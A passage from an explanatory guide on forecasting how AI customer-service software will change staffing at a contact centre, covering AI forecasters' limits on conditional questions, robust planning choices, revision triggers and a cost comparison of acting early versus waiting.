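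The forecast has to be conditional on people actually using the AI. At the software company with the doubling target, management's order had little effect until people changed how they worked.

She might also ask an AI forecaster, a system that searches for evidence and produces probabilities. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that the best ones now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary tournament questions. They are less proven on conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander they thought current systems were still worse than the best human forecasters on conditional questions, and they are preparing a better test.

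A conditional forecast can also be accurate and still mislead her. For example, struggling companies may be the most eager to buy the software, so a forecaster who predicts fewer agents a year later at centres that buy it could be right even if the software had no effect. The planner wants to know what the software would cause, which requires comparing centres that were alike beforehand. AI forecasters could attempt this by making many conditional forecasts that hold other circumstances fixed, but Alexander says there are no studies of how well this works.

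Hardly anyone has written about the planner's centre, so an AI forecaster can look up less about it than about the widely reported public events that most tournament questions concern. She would have to supply the pilot results and staffing records herself. She could then test the forecaster by giving it the records up to last December and asking for this year's call volumes, which she already knows. Asking several AI models instead of one would improve the forecast less than she might expect, because their errors tend to be correlated.

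### Choices that work across the range

Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to use forecasts to prepare for several futures, and to say beforehand what evidence would make them change course. A good choice for the planner is one she wouldn't regret whether the figure is 6% or 31%.

If the number of contacts stays the same, the centre will need between 138 and 189 agents. If 50 agents leave each year, the centre can fairly safely keep 11 of those posts empty, and it could reach the central forecast of 166 within a year without dismissing anyone. With 10% more contacts, the central forecast rises to 183 agents and the top of the range to 208, which is more than the centre has now.

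Other choices also make it easier for her to change plans later. She can train agents to handle billing disputes, which the software will probably take over last. She can ask for a lease that lets the company give up a floor after a year, and for a contract under which the supplier charges per resolved contact, so that the supplier shares the cost if the software resolves fewer than expected. She should also draft a plan for the 52% case, even though it's unlikely, because finding other work for 100 people takes longer than leaving a few posts empty.

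The planner then sets her triggers, which are observations that will make her revise the forecast. She should do this before she sees any results, or she may explain away the ones she doesn't like.

| Observation | New central forecast | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Eight or more teams use the software by 30 June 2027 | 27% of staff time (54 agents) | Fill only essential vacancies |
| Two or fewer teams use it by then | 7% (13 agents) | Hire as usual and find out why |
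| It resolves only half of attempted contacts for two months | 12% (24 agents) | Pause the rollout to more teams |
| Repeat contacts rise by five percentage points | Recalculate with the new figure | Check which contacts fail |
| A law gives callers the right to a person | Recalculate the share attempted | Hire before the law takes effect |

A new AI model's record benchmark score is a good reason to rerun a few hundred old contacts through the software. The result of that test could change the forecast, even though the score alone wouldn't.

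Waiting for this evidence costs money, so she should compare that cost with the cost of acting too early. Suppose the company dismisses 60 agents now, as the consultant's forecast implies, and the software saves only 17% of staff time. The company will be 26 agents short. At $15,000 each for severance, hiring and training, that mistake will cost $390,000, not counting the customers who give up waiting.

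Now suppose the consultant is right and the company waits six months. If an average of 20 agents have too little to do in that time, at $4,000 a month each, the delay costs $480,000. Waiting is the cheaper choice as long as the chance *p* that he is right satisfies

**480,000p < 390,000(1 − p)**

which means a chance below 45%. Her forecast gives him about 11%, or about 21% if the steps have a correlation of 0.5, so she should wait in either case. She can't wait for everything, though. If the lease comes up for renewal in April, she will have to sign before the June figures arrive, and she should find out now what the landlord would charge for a one-year extension.
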